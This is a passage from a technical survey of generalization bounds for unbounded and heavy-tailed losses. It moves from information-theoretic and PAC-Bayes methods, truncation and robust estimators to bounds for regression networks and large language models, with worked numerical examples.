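A single example determines W only partly, so I(W;zᵢ) can be finite. Here σ² is the variance factor of ℓ(W̄, z).

### The Gaussian-mean example

Let the data be n independent samples from a Gaussian with unknown mean μ and variance 1, let W be the sample mean, and let the loss be (w − z)². The expected loss is 1 + 1/n on a fresh example and 1 − 1/n on a training example, so the expected gap is 2/n, or 0.02 for n = 100.

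The total mutual information is infinite. The correlation between W and one example is 1/√n, so for Gaussian variables

I(W;zᵢ) = ½ ln(n/(n − 1)) = 0.00503.

If W̄ is independent of z, then W̄ − z is Gaussian with variance 1 + 1/n = 1.01. The loss is 1.01 times a chi-square variable, whose lower tail is sub-Gaussian with variance factor 2 × 1.01² = 2.04. The bound is √(2 × 2.04 × 0.00503) = 0.143, seven times the true gap. Using the exact moment-generating function lowers the bound only to 0.137.

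The bound also shrinks at the wrong rate, like √(2/n) instead of 2/n, because the information shrinks like 1/(2n) and the variance factor tends to 2.

Wu and colleagues recover the right rate by subtracting the loss of the best hypothesis, μ. That loss has the same expected value on training and fresh data, so subtracting it leaves the expected gap unchanged. The subtraction also removes most of the noise. Because W̄ is close to μ, the excess loss (W̄ − z)² − (μ − z)² has a variance of about 4/n. With their variance factor of 8/n, the bound is 0.028.

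As noted earlier, the excess loss is not sub-Gaussian in the strict sense, but the argument needs its MGF at only one point. Write e(w, z) for the excess loss. Then exp(−e(w, z)/2) is the density at z of a Gaussian with mean w, divided by that of the true distribution. The expectation of such a ratio is 1 for every w. Changing the measure therefore gives −½E[e(W, zᵢ)] ≤ I(W;zᵢ), with no MGF term left. Adding the expected excess risk, 1/n, bounds the gap by

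1/n + 2 × 0.00503 = 0.0201.

This calculation uses the excess risk, which is normally unknown. Wu and colleagues avoid that with what they call the (η, c)-central condition:

ln E exp(−η·e(W̄, z)) ≤ −cη·E[e(W̄, z)] for one η > 0 and one c between 0 and 1.

Under this condition, the expected excess risk is at most 1/c times the expected excess loss on the training set, plus the average of I(W;zᵢ) divided by cη. If an algorithm minimises the empirical risk, its excess loss on the training set is at most 0, so its expected excess risk shrinks at least as fast as the average mutual information. In the Gaussian example they choose η = 1/8 and c = ½ and bound the gap by 7/n, which is 0.07 at n = 100. The exact MGF allows η = 0.45 and c just below 0.1, which lowers the bound to 0.022. Applying the same condition to the loss itself instead of the excess loss fails because the resulting bound tends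 to a positive constant.

### Blocks of examples

*Block-Sample MAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds* (2026) interpolates between single examples and the whole training set. It divides the n examples into blocks S₁, S₂, … of m examples each. Let Q be a prior, and let Dⱼ be the expected KL divergence from Q of the distribution of W given only the block Sⱼ. If every w has a loss with variance factor σ², then

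E[R(W) − R̂(W)] ≤ √((2σ²/n)·ΣDⱼ).

With blocks of size n this is an in-expectation PAC-Bayes bound, and with blocks of size 1 it is close to the per-example bound. The paper's example is again the sample mean, with squared error capped at 1. With a suitable Gaussian prior, Dⱼ = m/(2(n − m)), and since σ² = ¼ the bound is ½/√(n − m). For n = 100 this is 0.050 with single examples, 0.071 with two blocks of 50 and infinite with one block of 100. The true gap is about 0.004. The paper's values are smaller because its bound for losses in [0, 1] uses Pinsker's inequality with a constant too small by a factor of √2, an error that does not affect the sub-Gaussian bound above.

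The paper also claims that it is enough for ℓ(W, z) − R(W) to be sub-Gaussian when W comes from Q and z is an independent example. This is true for blocks of size 1 but false for larger ones. Suppose each example consists of a million fair coins. Hypothesis j has loss 0 or 2 depending on coin j, and one further hypothesis always has loss 1. Let Q give probability ½ to the constant hypothesis and share the rest equally among the others. For a single independent draw, the MGF is cosh²(t/2), so the variance factor is ½. An algorithm that picks the coin hypothesis with the smallest training loss has a divergence of ln(2,000,000) = 14.5. With one block of 10,000 examples, the claimed bound is 0.038, but the expected gap is 0.049. The mistake, as in the PAC-Bayes corollary, is to factorise an expectation over examples that share one hypothesis.

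A bound on the expected gap does not generally give a good high-probability bound. *Block-Sample MAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds* constructs an algorithm that, with probability 1/(n ln n), memorises most of the training set and has a gap close to 1, and otherwise returns a harmless hypothesis. The bound on the expected gap shrinks like 1/√n. A bound of the form Aₙ + Bₙ ln(1/δ) that holds with failure probability δ, with Aₙ tending to 0, would have to be close to 1 at δ = 1/(n ln n), so Bₙ can shrink no faster than 1/ln n. The losses here lie in [0, 1], so truncation cannot help. The high-probability theorem of Xu and Raginsky accordingly depends on I(S;W)/δ.

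### Truncation inside an expectation

Since these theorems bound an expectation, the bound has to include the contribution of data outside the region. Clipping the loss is the simplest way to do this. In the Gaussian-mean example, clipping at b gives a per-example bound of b√(I(W;zᵢ)/2) plus the clipping bias. The best b is about 3.9, which gives a total of 0.28, twice the bound from the lower tail.

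Wang and Mao (2024), in *Generalization Bounds via Conditional f-Information*, obtain a much better result by comparing two losses. For each i, they draw two examples and toss a fair coin U to decide which one goes into the training set. Let D be the loss of W on the first example minus its loss on the second, and let G be the test loss minus the training loss, which is D or −D depending on U. The expected gap is the average of E[G] over i. If D were independent of U, E[G] would be 0.

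1. Choose a threshold C and a number t with |t| < 1/C. Let h = ln(1 + tG) if |D| ≤ C, and h = 0 otherwise.
2. If the coin were independent of D, G would be equally likely to be D or −D, so E exp(h) would be exactly 1. The change-of-measure inequality therefore gives E[h] ≤ I(D;U), without any assumption about the MGF of the loss.
3. Bounding the logarithm from below by a quadratic and choosing the best t shows that the part of E[G] with |D| ≤ C is at most √(2(E[D²; |D| ≤ C] + C·|E[G; |D| ≤ C]|)·I(D;U)) in absolute value.
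4. Hölder's inequality bounds the part with |D| > C. In one version, this part is at most P(|D| > C)^(1/4) · (E[D⁴])^(1/4) · √χ², where χ² is another measure of the dependence between D and U and never exceeds 1.

Step 4 combines the tail probability with a moment of the loss. For the loss that equals ten million on one example in a million, the fourth moment is so large that no threshold below ten million makes the tail term small.

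The threshold C also loosens the bound less than the range does in Hoeffding's lemma, because in step 3 the main term is the second moment of D and C multiplies only the gap, which is usually small. Wang and Mao give √2·C as an upper limit for the factor in front of √I(D;U), but under the formula it can be as large as 2C.

They call a loss with sub-Gaussian or sub-gamma tails "almost bounded", because a suitable threshold makes the tail term negligible. One of their illustrations sets the threshold at C = σ, where σ² is twice the variance factor used here. The tail bound is then 2/e, or about 0.74, which is not small. For sub-Gaussian differences, a threshold of order σ√(ln n) reduces the tail term to order 1/n.

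The method works well in the Gaussian-mean example, where it gives a bound with the correct 1/n rate without subtracting the loss of the best hypothesis. In this example, G is a product of two Gaussian variables, each with variance 2, whose correlation is 1/n. The density of such a product implies that the log-odds of the coin given D have absolute value almost exactly |D|/n. For n = 100 this gives I(D;U) = 5.0 · 10⁻⁵, a hundredth of the information between W and one example. With C = 30, the main term is 0.0215 and the tail term is 0.0005, so the bound is 0.022.

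## When the tails are too heavy: weaker assumptions

The truncated range only had to grow like ln n for the Gaussian NLL, but it has to grow like a power of n for a loss with a power-law tail. Suppose ℓ ≥ 0 and E[ℓᵖ] ≤ m_p for every hypothesis. Markov's inequality gives P(ℓ > b) ≤ m_p/bᵖ, so setting b = (n·m_p/δ₁)^(1/p) keeps all n training losses at or below b with probability at least 1 − δ₁. With p = 2, m₂ = 1, n = 10,000 and δ₁ = 0.01, the range is 1,000, and Hoeffding's bound at δ₂ = 0.04 is 12.7. More data doesn't reduce this bound, because at p = 2 the range grows like √n and cancels the 1/√n in Hoeffding's inequality.

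A convenient test case is a loss with P(ℓ > t) = (1 + t)⁻⁵. Its mean is ¼, its second moment is 1/6 and its fourth moment is 1. Its fifth and higher moments are infinite, and so is its MGF at every positive argument.

### Alquier's truncation

In PAC-Bayes at temperature λ, the exponent contains each example's loss multiplied by λ/n. Alquier's 2006 doctoral thesis therefore clips the loss at b = n/λ, so each example contributes at most 1 to the exponent. As with any clipping, the proof needs no good event but must add the clipping bias. *A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments* develops the method for losses with a finite p-th moment.

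1. Write ℓ = min(ℓ, n/λ) + max(ℓ − n/λ, 0).
2. The first part lies in [0, n/λ], so a PAC-Bayes theorem for bounded losses applies to it.
3. The expectation of the second part is the integral of P(ℓ > t) from n/λ to infinity. By Markov's inequality it is at most the integral of m_p·t⁻ᵖ, which equals (m_p/(p − 1))·(λ/n)^(p−1).

For a λ fixed in advance, the result is that with probability at least 1 − δ, for all posteriors ρ and all γ > 1,

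E_ρ R(w) ≤ γ ln(γ/(γ − 1)) · (average clipped training loss) + γ(KL(ρ‖π) + ln(ξ/δ))/λ + (m_p/(p − 1))·(λ/n)^(p−1),

where ξ is at most 2 + √(2n). A larger λ shrinks the divergence term and enlarges the remainder. The choice λ = (n^(p−1)/m_p)^(1/p) makes both of order n^(−(p−1)/p), which is 1/√n for p = 2, n^(−3/4) for p = 4, and close to 1/n for large p.

For the test loss with p = 4 and n = 10,000, this gives λ = 1,000 and a threshold of 10. The remainder is at most 1/3 · 10⁻³ = 0.00033. A sharper constant comes from the inequality

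ℓ − b ≤ (1/p)·((p − 1)/p)^(p−1)·ℓᵖ/b^(p−1) for every ℓ ≥ 0,

in which the two sides touch at ℓ = bp/(p − 1). Alquier used it to define a modified loss, but it bounds the bias of ordinary clipping just as well. The remainder is then at most 0.00011, and its exact value is 0.000017.

With a divergence of 10, δ = 0.05 and an average training loss of 0.25, the divergence term is 0.018γ and the best γ is about 3.3. The bound is then 0.357, which exceeds the training loss by 0.107. This penalty is much larger than n^(−3/4) = 0.001 might suggest, partly because the bound multiplies the training loss by 1.19. The multiplier always exceeds 1, and the rate describes only the terms added to the multiplied loss. Bringing the multiplier closer to 1 requires a large γ, which enlarges the divergence term. If the training loss were 0, the multiplier would not matter, and the bound would be 0.018.

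We can also leave the loss unclipped. A nonnegative loss has a sub-Gaussian lower tail with variance factor m₂, and the PAC-Bayes–Chernoff theorem then gives the following bounds for the same posterior:

| Method | Known moment | Training loss 0.25 | Training loss 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping at 10 | m₄ = 1 | 0.357 | 0.018 |
| Clipping at 2.5 | m₄ = 1 | 0.307 | 0.011 |
| No clipping | m₄ = 1, so m₂ ≤ 1 | 0.317 | 0.067 |
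| No clipping | m₂ = 1/6 | 0.277 | 0.027 |

Truncation is therefore most useful when the model nearly fits its training data. Otherwise, a good bound on the second moment is more useful than a bound on the fourth.

The paper also proposes hard truncation as an improvement on clipping, because it lowers the training term. It reuses the remainder from clipping, but hard truncation removes a further b·P(ℓ > b) from the expected loss. The correct bound on the remainder is m_p·(λ/n)^(p−1), without the division by p − 1. This correction doesn't change the rates or the constant for p = 2, but for p = 4 the printed remainder is too small by a factor of three.

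### Variance instead of the second moment

Earlier PAC-Bayes bounds that use the variance instead of the raw second moment contain a factor of 1/δ and the chi-squared divergence, which can be far larger than the KL divergence. *A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments* writes the second moment as variance plus squared risk and solves the resulting inequality for the risk. This gives a bound with log(1/δ) in place of 1/δ and the KL divergence in place of the chi-squared divergence. One of its comparisons uses n = 10,000, δ = 0.025, a chi-squared divergence of 200, a training risk of 0.025 and a variance of 1. The earlier bounds are then between 0.26 and 0.92, and the new one is 0.17.

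The proof needs the variance of the loss when both the hypothesis and the example are random. It replaces this with the largest variance for any single hypothesis, which omits the variation in risk between hypotheses. A posterior that gives a small weight to hypotheses with enormous risk can violate the resulting theorem. If σ² does bound the total variance, the unclipped argument gives a simpler result. With k = (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(n/δ))/(n − 1) and √(2k) < 1,

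E_ρ R(w) ≤ (E_ρ R̂(w) + σ√(2k))/(1 − √(2k)).

In the same comparison this is 0.091.

### Fewer than two moments

If the variance is infinite, the lower tail of a nonnegative loss is still light. Eshima and colleagues use the inequality e^(−u) ≤ 1 − u + uᵖ/p, which holds for u ≥ 0 and 1 < p ≤ 2. Setting u = tℓ and taking expectations bounds the log-MGF of R(w) − ℓ by tᵖm_p/p. The Chernoff bound then gives, for a fixed hypothesis and with probability at least 1 − δ,

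R(w) − R̂(w) ≤ m_p^(1/p) · (p ln(1/δ)/((p − 1)n))^((p−1)/p).

For p = 2 this is the familiar second-moment bound. For a loss with P(ℓ > t) = (1 + t)^(−1.6), the mean is 1.67, the variance is infinite and the moment of order 1.5 is 14.2. With n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.56. The bound shrinks slowly, at the rate n^(−1/3), but its dependence on δ is still logarithmic.

*Generalization Bounds Under Heavy-Tailed Losses* (Aminian, 2026) proves uniform, information-theoretic and PAC-Bayes bounds with the same dependence on n. Its uniform bound covers finite classes. Eshima and colleagues extend it to infinite classes by adding twice the Rademacher complexity and replacing m_p with its largest value over the class. A finite p-th moment alone doesn't ensure that the Rademacher complexity tends to 0, so that has to be checked separately.

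There is also a bound for the expected gap. If the p-th root of E|ℓ − R(w)|ᵖ is at most M for every w, with 1 < p < 2, *Generalization Bounds via Vector-Valued Lp Correlation Vα* (2026) shows that

|E[R(W) − R̂(W)]| ≤ 2^(1/p) · M · V · n^(−(p−1)/p),

where V measures the dependence between the learned hypothesis W and the training set. This bound uses the centred moment, so a large mean doesn't hurt it, but V can be infinite.

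The upper tail of the training average is much heavier. In the example with exponent 1.6, about 0.4% of training sets of size 10,000 contain a loss above 10,000, and one such loss raises R̂(w) by more than 1. A moment assumption alone cannot give a bound on R̂(w) − R(w) that depends logarithmically on δ.

Lei, Bonnerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Stability analysis under Finite Lp Moments*, accept this and prove a two-sided bound for stable algorithms. They let H(z, z′) bound the change in loss when z′ replaces the training example z, and let G(z, z′) bound the change when the test example moves from z to z′. Separating the two avoids the overly strict condition in Kontorovich's stability theorem. Up to constants, for p ≥ 2, the gap is at most

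EH + (‖H‖₂√n + ‖G‖₂/√n)·√ln(1/δ) + (‖H‖ₚn^(1/p) + ‖G‖ₚn^(−(1−1/p)))·δ^(−1/p),

where ‖H‖ₚ is the p-th root of E[Hᵖ]. If H is of order 1/n, the second term is of order 1/√n and the third shrinks like n^(−(1−1/p)). The third term dominates for very small δ. In their simulation of ridge regression with heavy-tailed noise, the distribution of the gap looks Gaussian for moderate deviations and then changes to a power law.

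### Relative-deviation bounds

Another approach reduces an unbounded loss to yes-or-no questions about whether ℓ(w, z) > t, one for each hypothesis w and threshold t. The risk is the integral of P(ℓ(w, z) > t) over t, and the average training loss is the integral over t of the fraction of training examples with loss above t.

An ordinary uniform bound on the difference between probabilities and frequencies would be useless here, since integrating a constant error over all t gives infinity. A relative-deviation bound makes the error smaller for rarer events. It states that, with high probability, P(ℓ > t) exceeds the training frequency by at most a·√P(ℓ > t) for all w and t at once. Integrating gives

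R(w) − R̂(w) ≤ a · ∫ √P(ℓ > t) dt.

The integral is finite if the loss has a finite moment of some order p > 2. For the test loss, the integrand is (1 + t)^(−2.5) and the integral is 2/3.

Cortes, Greenberg and Mohri (2013), in *Relative Deviation Learning Bounds and Generalization with Unbounded Loss Functions*, bound the integral by Λ_p·m_p(w)^(1/p), where m_p(w) is the p-th moment for the hypothesis w and Λ_p = 2^(−2/p)·(p/(p − 2))^((p−1)/p). The factor a is

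a = 2√((d ln(2en/d) + ln(4/δ))/n),

where d is the pseudo-dimension of the losses, a measure of how many different patterns of answers the questions can produce on a sample. With d = 20, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, a is 0.255. For p = 4, Λ_p is 1.19, so a fourth moment of 1 gives a bound of 0.30. Using the exact integral instead reduces it to 0.17.

The theorem requires a finite d for the class as a whole, but the moment can differ between hypotheses. Many older theorems require an envelope, a single function with finite expectation that lies above the loss of every hypothesis. In the running example, no envelope exists if w can be any vector, because the choice of w can make the squared error arbitrarily large at almost any point. The relative-deviation bound still works. With Gaussian data, the fourth root of the fourth moment of the loss's quadratic part is 3.2 times that part's mean, for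 every w. The bound is therefore a multiple of the quadratic risk, and once n is large enough to make that multiple less than 1, we can solve for the risk. For a general class, a numerical bound still requires an upper limit on m_p(w), which cannot be determined from the training data.

For 1 < p ≤ 2, Cortes and colleagues integrate only up to a finite threshold and bound the rest by the moment. The rate becomes n^(−(p−1)/p), up to logarithmic factors. They also prove the opposite inequality, for R̂(w) − R(w), with the empirical moment in place of m_p(w). A single huge training loss also makes the empirical moment huge, so this bound does not contradict the power-law tail above.

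Vapnik stated one-sided versions in 1998, but Cortes and colleagues found the proofs incorrect or incomplete. Greenberg and Mohri proved one of the missing steps, which was that a binomial variable with n trials and success probability above 1/n equals or exceeds its mean with probability at least ¼.

### Changing the estimator

The other option is to keep a weak assumption and replace the training average with an estimate less sensitive to large losses. The median-of-means estimator divides the sample into K blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. A single enormous loss can therefore affect only one block average. If the test losses, which have variance 0.104, are divided into 25 blocks of 400, each block average has standard deviation 0.016. By Chebyshev's inequality, it lies within 0.032 of the mean with probability at least ¾. The median can be further away only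 if at least 13 block averages are, and by Hoeffding's inequality this has probability at most exp(−25/8) = 0.044. A smaller failure probability δ requires more blocks, with K proportional to ln(1/δ), so the error grows only like √ln(1/δ).

Catoni's approach softens the truncation instead. Holland (2019), in *PAC-Bayes under potentially heavy tails*, estimates the risk by

(s/n) · Σ ψ(ℓᵢ/s),

where ψ(u) = u − u³/6 for |u| ≤ √2 and ψ stays constant beyond. Small losses pass through almost unchanged, and a loss above √2·s contributes no more than 0.94s. The analysis needs only the inequality ψ(u) ≤ ln(1 + u + u²/2) and its mirror image.

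1. Exponentiating and taking expectations gives E exp(Σψ(ℓᵢ/s)) ≤ exp(n(R/s + m₂/(2s²))). The left side is always finite because ψ is bounded.
2. By Markov's inequality, the estimate exceeds R by at most m₂/(2s) + s ln(1/δ)/n, with probability at least 1 − δ.
3. The best scale is s = √(n·m₂/(2 ln(1/δ))), which makes the error √(2m₂ ln(1/δ)/n). The mirror-image inequality gives the same bound on the other side.

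For the test loss with n = 10,000 and a failure probability of 0.025 on each side, s is 15 and the error is 0.011. A training loss of 1,000 would raise the ordinary average by 0.1 but this estimate by only 0.0014. Holland states the same error bound, but the printed proof adds artificial random noise, and its choice of parameters gives a constant 1.5 times as large. The direct argument above gives the stated constant.

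The robust estimate does not improve an upper bound on the risk of a nonnegative loss, because the ordinary average already has the same error bound in that direction. It helps when a proof also requires a lower bound on the risk, for example to compare a learned hypothesis with the best one, or when the loss is unbounded in both directions.

Holland's PAC-Bayes theorem replaces the training average with the soft-truncated estimate. It requires three finite moments and a bound M₂ on the second moment that holds for every hypothesis. Apart from a term for the quality of the prior and a remainder of order 1/n, the penalty is

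(KL(ρ‖π) + ½ ln(8πM₂/δ²) + M₂ − 1)/√n.

With a divergence of 10, M₂ = 1/6, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, this penalty is 0.129. For the same posterior, the unclipped bound for the ordinary average had a smaller penalty of 0.027, mostly because the divergence is under a square root in that bound.

With a robust estimator, the guarantee concerns the robust estimate instead of the reported training loss. For soft truncation of a nonnegative loss, an upper bound on the risk still holds if the training loss replaces the robust estimate, because ψ(u) ≤ u and the estimate never exceeds the ordinary average. A median-of-means estimate can exceed the ordinary average. If three equal-sized blocks have averages 0, 1 and 1, the median is 1 but the overall average is 0.67. With either estimator, a model trained to minimise the ordinary average may not minimise the robust estimate.

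Some methods therefore change the training objective. *Empirical Risk Minimization for Losses without Variance* (Fang, Li and Samorodnitsky) minimises a Catoni-type estimate and bounds the excess risk when only a moment of order between 1 and 2 is finite. *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (Aminian, 2025) studies the logarithm of averaged exponentials of the losses, which gives large losses less weight when the tilt is negative. With a finite moment of order p between 1 and 2, its rate is again n^(−(p−1)/p). For unbounded inputs, *Sharper Generalization Bounds for Transformer* cites Høgsgaard and Paudice (2025), who use median-of-means.

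### Bounding the excess risk instead

*Fast Rates for General Unbounded Loss Functions* (Grünwald and Mehta, 2020) bounds the excess risk R(w) − R(w*), where w* is now the best hypothesis in the class. Subtracting the loss of w* again removes much of the noise, so the excess loss e(w, z) can be well-behaved even when the losses themselves are heavy-tailed.

One approach places separate conditions on the two tails of the excess loss e(w, z). The strongest version of the lower-tail condition, the strong central condition, requires a number η > 0 such that E exp(−ηe(w, z)) ≤ 1 for every w. For log loss, it holds with η = 1 if the model contains the true distribution, because the exponential is then a ratio of densities, as in the Gaussian-mean example.

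For the Gaussian NLL with a fixed s, let g = (w* − w)·x. The excess loss is (g² + 2εg)/(2s²). Averaging over the noise ε while holding the input fixed gives

E[exp(−ηe) | x] = exp(−(η/(2s²))·(1 − ητ²/s²)·g²).

This is at most 1 whenever η ≤ s²/τ², and s²/τ² is 18 in the running example. The same η works for every coefficient vector, even though κ(w) is unbounded. The squared error is a rescaled version of the same loss, so the calculation covers it too. The result holds for any distribution of the inputs, even one with infinite fourth moments, where the loss of any w other than w* has infinite variance. But if the noise ε has power-law tails on both sides, the expectation is infinite for every η > 0 unless g = 0.

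The PAC-Bayes proof then becomes very short. Let A(w) = −(1/η) ln E exp(−ηe(w, z)), and let ê(w) be the average excess loss on the training set. For each w, the expectation of exp(nη(A(w) − ê(w))) is exactly 1, so no MGF term remains after the change of measure. With probability at least 1 − δ, for all posteriors,

E_ρ A(w) ≤ E_ρ ê(w) + (KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ))/(ηn).

The last step is to replace A(w) with the excess risk, which can be much larger. If the excess loss is ten million on one example in a million and 0 otherwise, A(w) is 10⁻⁶ at η = 1, but the excess risk is 10. The witness condition rules this out by requiring constants u and c > 0 such that, for every w, excess losses of at most u account for at least a fraction c of the excess risk. The excess risk is then at most a constant times A(w), for η strictly below the largest value the central condition allows.

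In the running example, the witness condition fails if w can be any vector, because for any fixed u, nearly all the excess losses of a sufficiently distant hypothesis exceed u. The condition holds if ‖w‖ ≤ 1, and the excess risk is then at most 1.55·A(w) at η = 1. For the Bayesian posterior restricted to this ball, with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the average excess training loss is about 0.001 and the divergence is 41.5. These values give a bound of 0.0085 on the excess risk. With a million examples the bound is 0.00016, so it falls almost as fast as 1/n.

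The theorem bounds the excess risk, so it shows that learning finds a hypothesis almost as good as the best available. It doesn't guarantee that this hypothesis performs well. If every hypothesis in a class has risk 1,000, every one has zero excess risk. We can't recover the risk by adding R(w*), because w* is unknown. A bound on the gap R(w) − R̂(w), by contrast, limits how far the risk can exceed the training loss.

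### Choosing a method

The table omits logarithmic factors in n. Unless otherwise noted, the loss is nonnegative and the guarantee is an upper bound on the risk.

| What is known about the tail | Method | Dependence on n | Dependence on δ | Needed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Gaussian or sub-gamma | Chernoff bound, no truncation | 1/√n | √ln(1/δ) | Variance factor, and scale if sub-gamma |
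| Finite second moment | Ordinary average, lower tail only | 1/√n | √ln(1/δ) | Bound on the second moment |
| Finite moment of order p > 2, training loss near 0 | Alquier's truncation | n^(−(p−1)/p), plus a multiple of the training loss | ln(1/δ) | Bound on the p-th moment, λ |
| Finite moment of order p > 2, no envelope | Relative deviations, Cortes and colleagues | 1/√n | √ln(1/δ) | Pseudo-dimension, moment of each hypothesis |
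| Finite moment of order 1 < p < 2 | One-sided bounds, Aminian and Eshima and colleagues (2026) | n^(−(p−1)/p) | ln(1/δ)^((p−1)/p) | Largest p-th moment, complexity of the class |
| Finite centred moment of order 1 < p < 2, expected gap only | *Generalization Bounds via Vector-Valued Lp Correlation Vα* (2026) | n^(−(p−1)/p) | none | Centred moment, dependence V |
| Finite moment of order p ≥ 2, both directions, ordinary average | Stability, Lei and colleagues (2026) | 1/√n if H is of order 1/n | √ln(1/δ) plus a δ^(−1/p) term | Moments of H and G |
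| Finite second moment, both directions, one hypothesis | Soft truncation or median-of-means | 1/√n | √ln(1/δ) | δ, and the second moment to set s |
| Light-tailed noise, possibly heavy-tailed inputs | Grünwald and Mehta, excess risk only | 1/n | ln(1/δ) | η, witness constants |

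## Bounding the loss of neural networks by design or by measurement

Every method so far requires a number known in advance, such as the loss's range, variance factor or a moment. We could calculate it in the running example, but we don't know the data distribution for a neural network trained on real data. One solution is to design the model or the loss function so that the loss can't exceed a known limit. Researchers also estimate the tail from observed losses, or assume that the inputs have light tails.

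### Regression networks

A regression network's design can enforce some of the limits that keep the Gaussian NLL bounded. If the network computes its standard deviation s as s_min + ln(1 + eᵃ) from an unrestricted output a, then s never falls below s_min. If it passes its prediction through B·tanh, the result stays within [−B, B]. Limits on the label have to come from the data, for example from the scale of the measuring instrument. If labels also lie in [−B, B], the residual is at most 2B in absolute value and, for a fixed s, the loss has a range of at most 2B²/s². With B = 3.31, the label limit used earlier, and s = 1/3, this bound is about 197.

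Clipping the loss at a cap bounds it without requiring bounded labels. If the clipped loss is the quantity of interest, there is no clipping bias to add, but the guarantee then doesn't distinguish a loss far above the cap from one just above it. Examples whose loss is above the cap also contribute nothing to training on the clipped loss, because their gradient is zero.

A better option for bounded labels is to mix the predicted Gaussian with a uniform density on [−B, B], with weight α on the uniform part. The mixed density is at least α/(2B) on this interval, so the loss is at most ln(2B/α). The mixed density is also at least 1 − α times the original, so mixing raises the loss on any example by at most −ln(1 − α), which is 0.105 for α = 0.1. With this α and the same B, the range of the loss falls from 197 to 4.3 at s = 1/3, and from about 219,000 to 7.8 at s = 0.01.

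Squared error is easier to bound. Tran (2026), in *Human-Centered Learning Mechanics*, clips predictions to [0, 1] and uses labels 0 and 1, so the loss lies in [0, 1] and its variance factor is ¼ for any data. The learner receives only a noisy seven-number summary of its training data, which limits the mutual information. With 256 images of the digits 0 and 1, the bound on the expected generalisation gap is 0.126 at the lowest noise level, while the estimated gap is 0.003. At the highest noise level the bound falls to 0.036, but accuracy also falls, from 97.4% to 92.6%.

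### Smoothing a language model's predictions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each of the V tokens that could come next. Its loss is the cross-entropy −ln p, where p is the probability it gave the actual next token. Because V is finite, mixing the model's probabilities with a uniform distribution over the tokens bounds the loss without any assumption about the text. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) call this prediction smoothing in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*.

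1. Replace p with (1 − α)p + α/V.
2. Since p lies between 0 and 1, the new probability lies between α/V and 1 − α + α/V.
3. The loss therefore lies between −ln(1 − α + α/V) and ln(V/α).
4. Subtracting these limits gives the range, ln(1 + (1 − α)V/α).

For V = 50,000 and α = 0.1, the range is ln 450,001 = 13.0 nats, or 18.8 bits (a nat, the unit for natural logarithms, is 1.44 bits). Reducing α to 0.001 raises the range only to 17.7 nats, while the largest possible increase in the loss falls from 0.105 to 0.001 nats.

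Limiting the model's outputs directly works less well. A language model computes a score for each token and converts the scores to probabilities by exponentiating and normalising them. If all scores lie between −5 and 5, the loss has a range of 19.6 nats, and the model cannot give any token a probability above 31%.

The resulting guarantee covers the smoothed model. If the original model gives probability 0 to a token that occurs once in a million positions, the original model's population risk is infinite, but that token adds only 0.000013 nats to the smoothed model's risk. Unlike a clipped log-loss, the smoothed loss is the log-loss of a probability distribution, so someone could deploy the smoothed model. With α = 0.1, however, the model would draw about one in ten generated tokens uniformly from the whole vocabulary.

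### Bound values for language models

Lotfi and colleagues chose smoothing because the log-loss of a language model has no obvious sub-Gaussian tail. They also rejected the hypothesis-dependent range of Haddouche and colleagues, because it grows exponentially with the number of layers in a language model. The second-moment bound on the lower tail would also need a known limit on the second moment.

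Tokens within a document depend on each other, so the 2023 paper treats whole documents as the independent examples. The loss of a document is its average loss per token, which has the same range Δ. For m documents and a prior probability P(h) for each model h, Hoeffding's inequality and a weighted union bound give, with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ·√((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2m)).

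The prior gives more probability to models with shorter descriptions, so ln(1/P(h)) is roughly the compressed size of the model in nats. The description includes α, so α can be chosen after training.

To make the description short enough, they trained variants of GPT-2, an early language model by OpenAI, while letting the weights change in only a small number of directions. For the version with 124 million parameters, the bound is 12.12 bits per token. This is non-vacuous, meaning better than uniform guessing, which has a loss of 15.62 bits. The same model's validation loss is 10.53. Ordinary training lowers the validation loss to 4.35 but raises the bound to 70.76. For compressed models with 354 to 849 million parameters, the bounds are between 11.95 and 12.10. The drawback is that the compressed models often produce ungrammatical text.

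*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues, 2024) treats tokens, instead of documents, as the data points. Given the preceding text, the smoothed loss on the next token lies in an interval of width Δ, so Hoeffding's lemma bounds its conditional log-MGF. Summing these bounds over the tokens, as in the proof of McDiarmid's inequality, gives the same formula with m equal to the number of tokens.

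This larger m allows much milder compression. The paper obtains non-vacuous bounds for models up to LLaMA2-70B, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model, after rounding the weights to a few bits each. A rough calculation shows why this works. At 2 bits per parameter, the model's description takes 97 billion nats. The dataset used for the bounds has 1.2 trillion tokens, so with Δ = 13.0 the penalty is 2.6 nats, well below the 10.8-nat loss from guessing uniformly over 50,000 tokens.

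However, the guarantee now bounds only the expected loss when the next token is redrawn after each context in the training data, so it does not cover new contexts.

### From the range to a measured variance

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) bounds the same quantity but replaces the Hoeffding-type inequality with a Bernstein-like one. It covers models trained with about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the best ratio for a fixed computing budget.

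Let X be the smoothed loss on the next token, and let Y be a forecast of X computed from the preceding tokens, here the average loss under the model's own predicted distribution. Suppose X − Y is always less than Δ, and choose t between 0 and 1/Δ.

1. Define v(a) = a − ln(1 + a), which is about a²/2 for small a. Then exp(t(EX − X) − v(t(Y − X))) equals exp(t(EX − Y)) · (1 + t(Y − X)), where EX is the expected loss given the preceding tokens.
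2. Write μ = t(EX − Y). The conditional expectation of the right side is (1 − μ)exp(μ), which is at most 1.
3. Multiplying over all n tokens gives a variable with expectation at most 1. By Markov's inequality, t times the average gap is at most ln(1/δ)/n plus the average of v(t(Y − X)), with probability at least 1 − δ.

The last term measures the variation of the losses on the training data, so the theorem doesn't need a variance known in advance. A union bound over models and over k values of t then gives

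gap ≤ ΔC + Σ√C, with C = (model size in nats + ln(k/δ))/n,

where Σ comes from the measured variation. The range now multiplies C instead of √C.

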